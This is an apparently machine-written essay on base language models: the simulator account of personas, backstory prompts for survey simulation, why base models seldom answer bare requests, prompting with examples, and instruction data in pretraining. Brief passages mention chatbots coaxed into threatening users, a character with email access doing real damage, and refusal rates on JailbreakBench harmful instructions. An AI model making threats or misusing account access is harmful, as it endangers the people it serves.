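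Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 chat models on a simpler game. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a player picks one number before hearing the question, the ten frequencies of "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the models they added up to less than 0.05, because these models answered no to almost every question. Three models came close to 1, but for one of them, a version of GPT-4o, this was probably a coincidence, since its frequencies totaled 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

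Huang and colleagues are probably right to conclude that the models do not commit to a hidden number, but their test does not separate commitment from superposition. Suppose that 30% of people asked to think of a number choose 7. An ideal predictor that commits to nothing would say yes to 7 in 30% of conversations, and its frequencies of yes answers for the ten numbers would also add up to 1. The observed totals near zero therefore fit a well-kept superposition no better than a fixed choice. These totals also come from chat models, whereas Shanahan and colleagues' account is mainly about base models.

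In a longer game, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions such as whether its object was heavier than a cat. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When Huang and colleagues told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, that figure rose to only 27.5%, so poor comparisons must have caused many of the contradictions.

Shanahan and colleagues point out that the program can easily fix this by having the model write the object down where the guesser does not see it. *Hangman* needs the same fix. In a transcript in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a chat model replies mid-game that its secret word is not written anywhere in the conversation, and offers to pick one that still fits the board, such as "RHYTHM" or "SYSTEM".

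### The simulator argument, premise by premise

The argument for calling a base model a simulator has four premises:

1. Next-token training brings a model's predictions close to the way texts in its corpus actually continue.
2. The way a text continues depends on what its speakers know and want, so good predictions require an estimate of this.
3. Text sampled from the model therefore continues as those speakers would continue it, and its characters pursue their aims.
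4. The model itself has no stake in these aims, because training scores its predictions and never the effects of its writing.

If all four hold, it makes sense to attribute knowledge and aims to the characters and treat the model as the rule that generates them.

Evidence that base models are calibrated for the next token supports the premise about training. Kang and colleagues tested this calibration on conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs, and people working through tasks together, using seven base models with 7 to 24 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. If a model's probabilities match the way people talk, it should give what a person wrote next about the same probability per token as its own output. The base models gave the two nearly equal probabilities, while the tuned versions gave human turns a much lower probability than their own. Near-equality does not prove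 a match, since a model could be equally uncertain about the wrong things. The base models also sometimes drifted off topic and lost track of a speaker's intentions over long exchanges.

The premise that predicting text requires an estimate of what speakers know and want is too strong, because a network may be able to use something cruder. Andreas reviews two studies that found such estimates in networks trained on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews positive or negative. In 2021, Li and colleagues studied networks trained on laboratory instructions and text adventures. When they edited a network's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the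 network never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. These experiments show that the internal states affect the output, but they cover only whether a customer is pleased or a beaker is full. Andreas calls such findings "narrow slices" of belief and intention.

During sampling, a language model continues its own output, so an unlucky token becomes evidence about the speaker and can create a persona by accident. Andreas imagines a model that happens to write that rutabagas are sentient. From then on, a plausible continuation has to fit an author who believes this. Sometimes no coherent author fits the text. In one of his samples, from a 2022 GPT-3 model, a narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother's death, then adds that her mother always made it for her as a child. Both sentences are fluent, but a person who remembered writing the first would hardly write the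 second.

The claim that the model has no stake in its characters' aims rests on the fact that next-token training never scores the model's own writing, so it cannot reward text for its effects. Removing this source of aims does not prove that a trained network has none, and Shanahan and colleagues offer no experiment that shows it. They argue that users who coax a chatbot into making threats have found a threatening character of the kind that fills the training data, not the model's true voice. They also warn that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning. The distinction may matter little for safety, because a character with access to an email account can do real damage whether or not the model has aims of its own.

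### Life stories as prompts

If a longer text narrows the range of possible speakers, a life story should produce a more definite persona than a list of traits. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* by having language models answer opinion polls in place of people. Cost is another reason to simulate participants. Kang (2026) estimates in *User Simulation via Language Models* that a simulated participant costs about $0.02 an hour, compared with $18 to $61 for a human recruited through a commercial platform.

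Moon and colleagues prompted pretrained models with "Tell me about yourself" in a question-and-answer format and sampled about 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. In one of these *backstories*, a person in their sixties recalls growing up poor in the backwoods and eating powdered milk mixed with Kool-Aid for breakfast. The day before payday, the mother would spend the narrator's allowance on roses at 29 cents a stem. Besides an age and a background, the story conveys a temperament and a manner of speaking that no list of demographic facts would contain.

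The team then matched people in a real survey with suitable stories. They prompted the model with a story and asked repeatedly for the narrator's age, sex, education and other traits to get a probability for each answer. The score for pairing a story with a respondent is the product of the probabilities of the respondent's actual traits. If the model describes the narrator as female in 95% of its answers, aged 50 to 64 in 70% and a graduate in 40%, the score for a 55-year-old female graduate is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.27. In the version that worked best with Llama, each respondent got the story with the highest score, even if someone else already had it. The team then prompted the model with the story and the respondent's demographic traits, followed by the survey questions one after another.

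The comparison used two base models, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, and six to eight questions from each of three Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. The surveys covered food and biomedicine (2016), politics (2021), and AI and human enhancement (2021). The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the respondents'. This distance measures how large a share of the answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two distributions equal. The last row gives the distance between the answers of two random halves of the respondents.

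| Prompt | Llama, food | Llama, politics | Llama, AI | Mixtral, food | Mixtral, politics | Mixtral, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography listing traits | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Traits as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Story written to fit the traits | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Free story, matched afterwards | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
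| Half of the people against the other half | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the matched stories came closest to the respondents in all three surveys, beating the better of the two trait lists by 3 to 10%. With Mixtral, they came closest in none; stories written to fit the traits did best in two surveys, and the short biography did best in the one on politics. The improvement of up to 18% that Moon and colleagues report appears in their comparison of well-matched with randomly matched stories. Random matching gave Llama a distance of 0.270 on the food survey, worse than either trait list, so a story that conflicts with the stated traits seems to make the results worse. Even with the best prompts, the models were about three to four times as far from the respondents as one half of the respondents was from the other.

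The team also compared how answers to different questions correlate, since someone's view on one issue helps predict their view on another. Some version of the story prompt came closest to the human correlations in all six cases, though three versions of it were tested against two trait lists. This is arguably better evidence for a persona than matching the overall percentages, which a model could do with answers that no single person would combine. Neither measure shows that the model, when given a particular story, answers as the matched respondent did.

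The earlier method could not reliably generate longer stories, so *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaced the single request with a long interview and had another language model review the answers. In the paper, Kang reports that base models prompted with these interviews reproduced partisan biases found in people, including overestimating how much the other party dislikes their own. The same Berkeley group ran all of these studies, so the method still needs independent tests.

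### Objections and replies

Some critics object that prediction is a different task from imitation, and sometimes a harder one. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, such as "8633 = 89 × 97". Its author could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factorise it to give "89" a high probability. Similarly, someone writing a lab report copies a measurement from an instrument, while the model has to predict it. Low loss on such text would require abilities that the writer never used, so training can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the corpus.

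The objection correctly describes the training task, and it rules out the idea that a perfect predictor would be a copy of a typical internet user. It is compatible with the simulator account, which is about what happens when a program samples from the model. But the objection also shows that the imitated writer can have information the model lacks. The writer of the list had the factors before the product, just as the player in 20 questions had a violin in mind. The model has only the text so far, so it must reconstruct what the writer already had or spread its probability over the possibilities.

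Others dislike the word "simulation" because it suggests that the network contains a small working copy of a person and advances it moment by moment, which nobody has shown. The word accurately describes how the text grows step by step, but it doesn't by itself describe what the network computes within a step. The editable beaker is evidence that the network internally tracks a situation to some extent, but it falls far short of showing a working model of Anna, with her memories and her reasons for wanting the key.

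A further objection is that a model cannot voice people who are missing from its data. The survey results partly support this. With Llama and the matched stories, the distance on the food survey was 0.200 for respondents aged 18 to 49 and 0.303 for those aged 65 and over. It was 0.233 for white respondents and 0.311 for all others. Small groups are harder to match, and the halves of these groups also differ more from each other, but those differences are much smaller than the gaps between the models and the people. A model can still combine familiar traits in new ways, so a character need not have a precedent in the corpus. The limit on ability is stricter. If a network cannot factorise a number, a brilliant mathematician in a story it writes will not find the factors either, except by luck. A capable model can, however, voice an incompetent character.

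### A character who makes mistakes

Suppose a base model is continuing a story about a nine-year-old's homework and has the child write "7 × 8 = 54". We can't tell from that line alone whether the model is portraying a child who gets her tables wrong or is itself unable to multiply.

Changing the speaker helps to separate them. Andreas gave a GPT-3 model a scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, she predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, she predicted that the ball would land first, and the text went on to explain why this was wrong. Here the mistake belonged to Pat, since the correct answer was available and followed in the next few sentences. (The model, text-davinci-002, had already had some post-training, so the example does not show what a pure base model would do.)

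Shanahan and colleagues propose asking a chatbot the same question many times to find out why it gives a false answer. If it is making something up, its answers should vary widely. If its training data is wrong or out of date, the answer should stay the same. For example, a model whose data ends before the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France, the 2018 winners, as champions. The test works less well when a model is writing a child's multiplication homework, because one run may portray a careless child and another a bright one, so the answers would vary even if the model could multiply perfectly.

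Making a convincing mistake also takes skill. A child who gets a multiplication problem wrong might well write 54, which is 6 × 9, but she is unlikely to write 3. A model that fails to imitate a nine-year-old's wrong answers may therefore be able to multiply but be bad at predicting which mistakes children make.

If a model answers a question correctly as any one speaker, it can produce the answer. It may still be able to do so if every speaker tried gets the question wrong, because another prompt might have worked. Andreas discusses an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a generic prompt, a model answered about 38% truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. So on roughly a fifth of the questions, the model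 answered falsely with the generic prompt but would have answered truthfully as the professor. The model may have got the other 42% wrong as the professor because it lacked the knowledge or because the professor was a poor choice of speaker. With the generic prompt, larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones. This would be odd if the models erred only because they lacked ability, but it makes sense if the larger models were better at predicting what people usually write.

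## Why a base model does not take a prompt as a request

In ordinary writing, an instruction is often followed by something other than an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 blog post that announced InstructGPT, shows how GPT-3 continued a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It wrote four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, each for a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained why in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) reports a similar list from Leike that begins with climate change, so the company had probably seen this behaviour more than once.

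### Answering, and answering because someone asked

GPT-3 did answer some bare questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered, nonsensically, that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets, and that the ball would then bounce off.

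A base model can also give a correct answer without taking the prompt as a request. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a base model that correctly completed the spelling of "necessary", then switched to Telugu and began counting the written syllables in a place name. A person who took the prompt as a request would have stopped after the spelling. The model produced the spelling as a likely continuation of the text, then continued the same text with the syllable exercise.

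Answering a request includes stopping in the right place, and base models are somewhat worse at this than tuned models. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) ran three base models and their tuned versions on four kinds of task, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The base models reached the limit without ending their text in 0.05 to 4.3% of runs, depending on the model and task, compared with at most 0.12% for the tuned versions. Even base models therefore rarely run to the limit, though a text that ends properly can still contain a lot that nobody asked for.

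A model can also match answers to questions without producing the answers. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that pretrained models give a good response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different, randomly chosen one. But the same models give even higher probabilities to strings that are not responses. Suppose that after a request to explain photosynthesis, a model gives one particular explanation a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a recipe for tiramisu 10⁻⁶⁰, and a second copy of the request 10⁻². (Any particular long text has a tiny probability.) The model ranks the explanation far above the recipe, but a program that looks for the most probable text will still print the copy of the request.

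A helpful prompt reveals much of this knowledge. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could state a target probability distribution, measuring error as the share of the probability that was in the wrong place. Because base models do not reliably follow bare instructions, the researchers gave the base model a worked example first. Its error was at most 0.10 on three of the five tasks and at most 0.20 on all of them. The tuned model's error was at most 0.10 on all five, so most of the ability was present before tuning.

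*Instruction following* means producing what someone requests because they requested it, across many kinds of request and without a specially arranged prompt. We can test the "because" without a theory of the model's motives, by changing the text. Suppose the request is to explain photosynthesis. If we replace "photosynthesis" with "tides" and leave the surrounding text alone, the output should switch to tides. A model can pass this test just by matching answers to questions. If we instead keep the request and change something irrelevant, for instance by removing a "Q:" or typing the request in capitals, a model that follows instructions should still explain photosynthesis. Base models often fail this second test, even if they pass the first.

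The text around an instruction sometimes changes the correct response. If a user writes "Translate into French: Explain photosynthesis to a six-year-old", they are asking for a translation, so an explanation of photosynthesis would be wrong. Following instructions therefore also requires distinguishing an instruction that someone is giving from one that a text only mentions.

### Where the other continuations come from

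Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The goals differ in practice because many instructions in the corpus aren't followed by a good answer. On a worksheet, the next line is usually another exercise, because pupils write their answers elsewhere. On a forum, someone may reply "do your own homework". In a novel, a teacher may tell a boy to explain photosynthesis, and a fire alarm may interrupt him before he answers. An article about teaching may quote an instruction and then criticise it.

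Several of GPT-3's outputs closely resemble such pages. Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments, including one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. When they asked what a list called C was for in a short program, it wrote four multiple-choice options, as on an exam, from "to store the value of C[0]" to "to store the value of C[i - 1]". When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it added another question, "What can you learn from socks?", and continued with a series of questions and answers.

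Ouyang and colleagues did not select among the outputs, but they chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so we can't tell from them how often GPT-3 failed. It answered the question about the program roughly half the time, as one would expect if answers and sets of options both commonly followed such questions.

Later base models behave similarly. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that these models respond to a user's question by repeating it, adding more questions, supplying background, or answering in a form that people find unhelpful.

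The prompt also carries no sign that it is addressed to the model. A person who finds a note saying "Explain photosynthesis to a six-year-old" can consider who left it and whether it was meant for her. The model receives the same tokens whether a user typed them or a program copied them from a worksheet. During pretraining, its input came from documents that people had written for other readers. It was trained extensively to continue such documents, with no separate training in responding to text addressed to it.

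Instruction-tuned models can make the opposite mistake and respond to text they are meant to continue. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes using models to continue existing English and Czech texts. Base models needed only the opening of each text. Instruction-tuned models tended to analyse the opening, summarise it or answer questions about it unless a standing instruction told them to continue it. The words of an opening alone therefore don't determine whether a model should extend it or respond to it.

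### The argument in figures

The mixture formula for kinds of document makes it possible to put these points together. Suppose the whole prompt is "Explain photosynthesis to a six-year-old", and that it could come from an exercise list, a page of questions and answers, or a text that quotes the instruction. With z again standing for the kind of document, the chance of an answer is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_z p(z | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, z)

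The figures below are invented. The last column shows how the probabilities of the three kinds change if the user puts "Q:" before the request and "A:" after it.

| Kind of document | Chance that an answer comes next | Probability of this kind, bare request | Probability of this kind, "Q: … A:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise list | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Questions and answers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
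| Text quoting the instruction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

For the bare request, the sum is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the model answers one time in five at a sampling temperature of 1. The possibility that the text is a page of questions and answers contributes 0.18 of that 0.20.

Pretraining would penalize a model that treated every such prompt as a request. Suppose the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to an answer coming next, when answers follow only 20% of the time. Its average loss on predicting whether an answer follows would be 2.69 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for a model that assigned the correct probability of 0.2, so gradient descent would make the first model answer less often. A base model that doesn't answer a bare request may be doing what it was trained to do.

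A low temperature can make a base model even less likely to answer the prompt. If the model continues with another exercise, the first word will very likely be "Explain", while an answer could begin with "Plants", "Imagine" or many other words. Suppose that "Explain" has a probability of 0.35 and the most common first word of an answer has a probability of 0.05, a ratio of 7 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio, making it 49 to 1. The model can therefore rarely produce an answer even when answers are quite probable as a group, because their probability is spread over many openings. This may have contributed to the homework page in the New Mexico example, which was generated at a temperature of 0.1.

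### Getting answers from the layout of the prompt

Adding "Q:" and "A:" raises the chance of an answer in the invented example from 0.20 to about 0.57 (0.04 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.05). The network itself does not change. The layout only has to be about forty times as common on question-and-answer pages as in exercise lists to shift the probabilities of those two kinds of text this far.

This layout can't raise the chance above 0.6, since even pages of questions and answers don't always answer the question next. Worked examples can raise it further by showing what sort of page this is. Suppose that half of these pages are well-kept reference pages, where an answer follows 95% of the time, and half are neglected forums, where it follows 25% of the time. Averaged together, they give the 0.6 in the table. Now put three questions in front of the request, each with its answer. Every answered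 question multiplies the odds in favour of a reference page by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. After three, the odds are about 55 to 1, and the chance that the next question gets an answer rises to 0.94. (This treats the examples as independent, which exaggerates their effect somewhat.)

The opening words of an answer have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues report that an untuned Llama-2 model answers a question fluently when the text after it begins "Thank you for asking! The", words that rarely appear in a list of exercises.

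A user can also leave out the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish asking for "a story about a wise frog" from giving examples of frog stories and from supplying the start of one. For a base model, the start of a story is often the best prompt, because the most likely continuation is the rest of the story. GPT-3's customers seem to have learned this, since they rarely submitted instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models. OpenAI therefore had to pay people to write the instructions it needed for its first round of training.

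To compare GPT-3 fairly with InstructGPT, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, placed before a user's request, would make GPT-3 follow instructions. They kept the text that produced the highest-scoring outputs, according to a model that predicted human preferences. Human judges preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the added text 71% of the time, so the added text closed only part of the gap.

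#### Sample conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues turned base models into rudimentary assistants with a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words long. In each, a person asks for help and an assistant responds politely, helpfully and accurately. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning. The user's real message follows the last conversation, then the label for the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

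The continuation would also include the person's next message. The researchers solved this by having the program end the reply when the model generates "Human:", the label that opens the person's turn. The user therefore sees only the model's side, even though the model is still predicting a two-sided conversation.

The fourteen conversations affected the model's behaviour as well as its layout. Prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous. This fits the account of personas, because a speaker who is courteous and careful in fourteen conversations would probably decline such a request. In comparisons by human judges, a shorter prompt with a single conversation gave worse results. The team left models with no prompt out of these comparisons because they would have been very unlikely to keep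 to the format or stop in the right place.

Larger models made better use of the prompt. Among models further trained on code, the prompt raised scores on two sets of programming problems for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters, but lowered them for the smaller models, which it seems to have confused.

Askell and colleagues also explain how prompting a model with a text differs from training on it. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a language model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. If developers instead train the model on that list and then give it an empty prompt, it will not immediately predict 64. Training changes which texts are probable in general, while a prompt changes what is probable after that particular text. Sample conversations in a prompt therefore work by making a helpful reply the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues similarly point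 out that a model prompted this way still works as a predictive model.

#### Chosen examples and fixed ones

If worked examples help, examples close to the user's question might help more. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tested this with an untuned Llama-2 model and a store of 9,716 requests, each with a response from GPT-3.5. For each new request, a search program found the most similar stored requests and put them in the prompt with their responses, closest match last. Each request followed "Question:" and each response followed "Here's an example answer:". Han used GPT-3.5 responses partly because the original data contained long exchanges between two parties, and a base model would have tended to continue those too.

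Lin and colleagues instead used the same prompt for every request. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with carefully written answers. The answers are friendly, use numbered points where they suit the subject, and end with a short summary. One question is about torturing a friend who stole money, and its answer offers sympathy and better suggestions. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

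The test used 1,000 requests, 800 ordinary and 200 meant to provoke harmful replies. OpenAI's models graded the outputs from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The "template only" rows show results for prompts that mark where the request ends and the answer begins but contain no examples.

| Model and method | Helpful | Factual | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, template only | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 |
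| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, examples chosen for each request | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed prompt with three examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, tuned by its makers | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B, template only | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B, fixed prompt with three examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, tuned by its makers | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

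With the fixed prompt, the untuned models were more helpful than their tuned versions, though still less safe. Replacing the prompt's three examples with a different three changed the average score of Mistral-7B, another base model, only from 4.63 to 4.64.

The automatic grading may have favored a familiar style, because the example answers imitate ChatGPT's manner and the graders were models from the same company. But human judges agreed with the automatic verdicts in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, so style is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

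All these layouts are ordinary text, which can be ambiguous. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks how the delimiter "User:" is typically used in model training. If the same string marks the start of a user's turn, the question seems to contain a new turn. Prompts can also produce an assistant that sounds convincing but describes itself incorrectly. Askell and colleagues worry that a model might imply it can book a flight because the helpful people in its training data could.

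### Would a better predictor recognise a sincere request?

One objection is that a good enough predictor should be able to tell a sincere request from a line on a worksheet, as people usually can. Very few exercise lists contain a sentence like "my daughter is six and wants to know why leaves are green, what do I tell her?", so a strong model would infer that a parent wants help and predict that help comes next. On this view, a model that continues an instruction with more instructions is simply weak, and better pretraining should fix the problem.

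The objection is right about messages like the parent's, whose wording is evidence of sincerity. But even when a predictor recognises a sincere request, several kinds of text could follow. On a parenting forum, the next post might explain chlorophyll, tell a story about another child's questions, or recommend asking the teacher. In the invented figures, a predictor that assigned 100% probability to a question-and-answer page would still answer only 60% of the time. When it did answer the parent, it would probably write as another parent on the forum, with whatever that person knew.

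Even a perfect predictor could not tell from a bare request whether it opens a worksheet or a sincere post if the same string opens both. It would minimize its loss by giving each the probability it has in the corpus. In the photosynthesis example, better training therefore brings the model's probability of answering closer to 0.20, not closer to 1. A poor predictor that overestimated the share of question-and-answer pages might answer more often, and further pretraining would then reduce its rate of answering.

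The experiments fit this division fairly well. Llama-2's helpfulness with the template alone rose from 3.05 at 7 billion parameters to 3.70 at 70 billion, even though the larger model ran in a compressed form, which if anything should have lowered its score. Askell and colleagues' larger models also benefited most from the sample conversations. In both cases the prompt contained evidence that an answer should follow, and stronger models used it better. But size did not make up for missing evidence in GPT-3. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These models are weak by the standards of 2026, and a frontier base model may well infer more from a short prompt, but it still could not recover a distinction that the prompt does not contain.

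The objection is stronger if the training text also includes many conversations in which an AI assistant answers requests. The argument requires that instructions in the training text are often followed by something other than compliance. With many such conversations, a bare request becomes better evidence that an answer comes next. The model would then answer more often, but still because such text usually continues that way.

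Even if this argument is right, it may not matter much, because a prompt of about a thousand tokens makes a base model quite helpful. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. Chat models also need specially arranged text, since each request reaches them inside a chat template. It would be odd to say that a model follows instructions when a few template markers surround the request but not when three worked examples precede it.

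A base model given Lin and colleagues' fixed prompt follows many kinds of instruction without any setup by the user. The base model alone does not, because the tendency to answer comes from the added text, and other text in the prompt can weaken that tendency. Suppose the user pastes in a worksheet of forty exercises and asks which is the hardest. The full prompt then contains the fixed prompt's three examples of a question followed by an answer, along with forty exercises that follow one another. The model may well name the hardest exercise, but writing a forty-first is also a plausible continuation.

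## When the training text already contains instructions and answers

When a base model fails to answer a bare request, the cause is partly next-token prediction and partly the text it was trained on. Since about 2022, that text has included more instructions paired with answers.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answer bare mathematics questions every time, but the older description of base models, that they do not follow instructions, is still common. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, repeats it and uses as an example Ministral-3-3B-Base, a small model from December 2025 that is a year newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

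### How instruction data gets into pretraining

Some instructions and answers get into the training text by accident, because people post chatbots' answers online and developers collect those pages along with everything else. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that it trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text, but noticed that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has not published the data, so outsiders can't tell how many of these answers there were. Its researchers acknowledged that a model trained on the web takes in whatever AI-generated text is already there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

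Filtering can also favour text that reads like an answer. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to score the quality of web pages. Its examples of good text came from sets of instructions with responses, conversations with chatbots, and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its examples of bad text were a sample of ordinary web pages. They then repeated high-scoring pages and dropped low-scoring ones. In one illustration, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% are removed. Even if people wrote every remaining page, the mix now has a larger share of explanatory prose, with or without a question before it.

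The most direct route is to add instructions on purpose. Many developers now end pretraining with *midtraining*, a shorter stage of next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. Olmo 3's midtraining used about 100 billion tokens. Grouping its published sources by type gives these totals:

| Kind of text in Olmo 3's midtraining | Tokens (billion) | Documents (million) |
|---|---|---|
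| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 | 128 |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 | 16 |
| Problems with written-out reasoning | 8.3 | 3 |
| Web pages, PDFs, code and mathematics | 71.6 | 88 |

The synthetic questions include Reddit posts turned into flashcards and questions based on Wikipedia. The instructions come from Flan, a large collection of language tasks reworded as instructions, and from Tulu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute built for instruction tuning. Ettinger and colleagues say they included the instructions and the reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The first three rows together make up 28% of the tokens in this stage and over 60% of the documents. With the main training mix included, they make up less than half a percent of the tokens.

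Olmo 3 is unusual mainly because its makers published the list. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) records that the midtraining data for Olmo 3's predecessor already included 17 billion tokens of Flan, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models add instruction data at this stage. In *OctoThinker* (2025), making instruction data only 1% of the midtraining mix was enough to improve results on mathematics, though the advantage appeared only after 150 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

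So small a share can matter because little else in the corpus looks like a bare instruction. Suppose that one web page in a thousand opens with one, and that an answer follows 20% of the time, as in the photosynthesis example. Now suppose that developers make 1% of the documents instruction data, all of which open with an instruction and 98% of which go on to answer it. In 100,000 documents, 99 web pages and 1,000 instruction documents then open this way. The chance of an answer is

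(99 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.98) / 1,099 = 0.91.

The overconfident model in that example gave an answer a probability of 0.9, which would be almost exactly right on this corpus. The real effect may be even larger, because midtraining is the last stage of pretraining to change the weights.

### Models that answer with no template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared how readily six base models answer questions. They were studying reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without instruction tuning first, and wanted to know what such a model could already do. They gave each model 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, without any added text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response tried to answer the question, correctly or not, or merely continued the text. They repeated the test with two templates. One,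 from DeepSeek's R1 project, introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. The other is Qwen's own chat format, with an instruction to reason step by step.

The three Qwen2.5 models answered all the questions they were given without a template. Llama-3.1-8B and two DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, so Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model".

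They also measured how many problems two of the Qwen models solved, on average, across five mathematics tests:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Worked examples make most base models more likely to answer, but these two models did much better without them. Liu and colleagues point out that Alibaba used question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in pretraining Qwen2.5-Math. They suspect, based on the model's behaviour, that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer as a single text. The mixture formula would then explain the table. If the model mostly saw answered problems with no labels around them, a bare problem is strong evidence of that kind of document, and a template or a row of examples is evidence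 against it.

The comparison with DeepSeek suggests that stray chatbot text has much less effect than prepared pairs. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on web pages containing OpenAI models' answers, yet it answered bare questions least often. It was the largest model in the test, with 685 billion parameters, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, answered every time. This counts against the idea that a model will answer questions if it predicts text well enough, whatever its training data contains. But the models differ in many other ways, and the test covered only mathematics, where the web may hold fewer chatbot answers than on other subjects.

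### Base models that refuse

Refusals seem to be a good way to detect chatbot text, because few people begin a reply with "As an AI". Three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. A response counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so the count misses some refusals that were worded differently.

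Each of these prompts marked the instruction as the user's and ended with a label for the assistant's turn, so none was a bare request. Qwen's base model handled the template from its chat version without trouble. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until "assistant" replaced "model" in the labels. LLaMA's prompt had plain "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:" labels.

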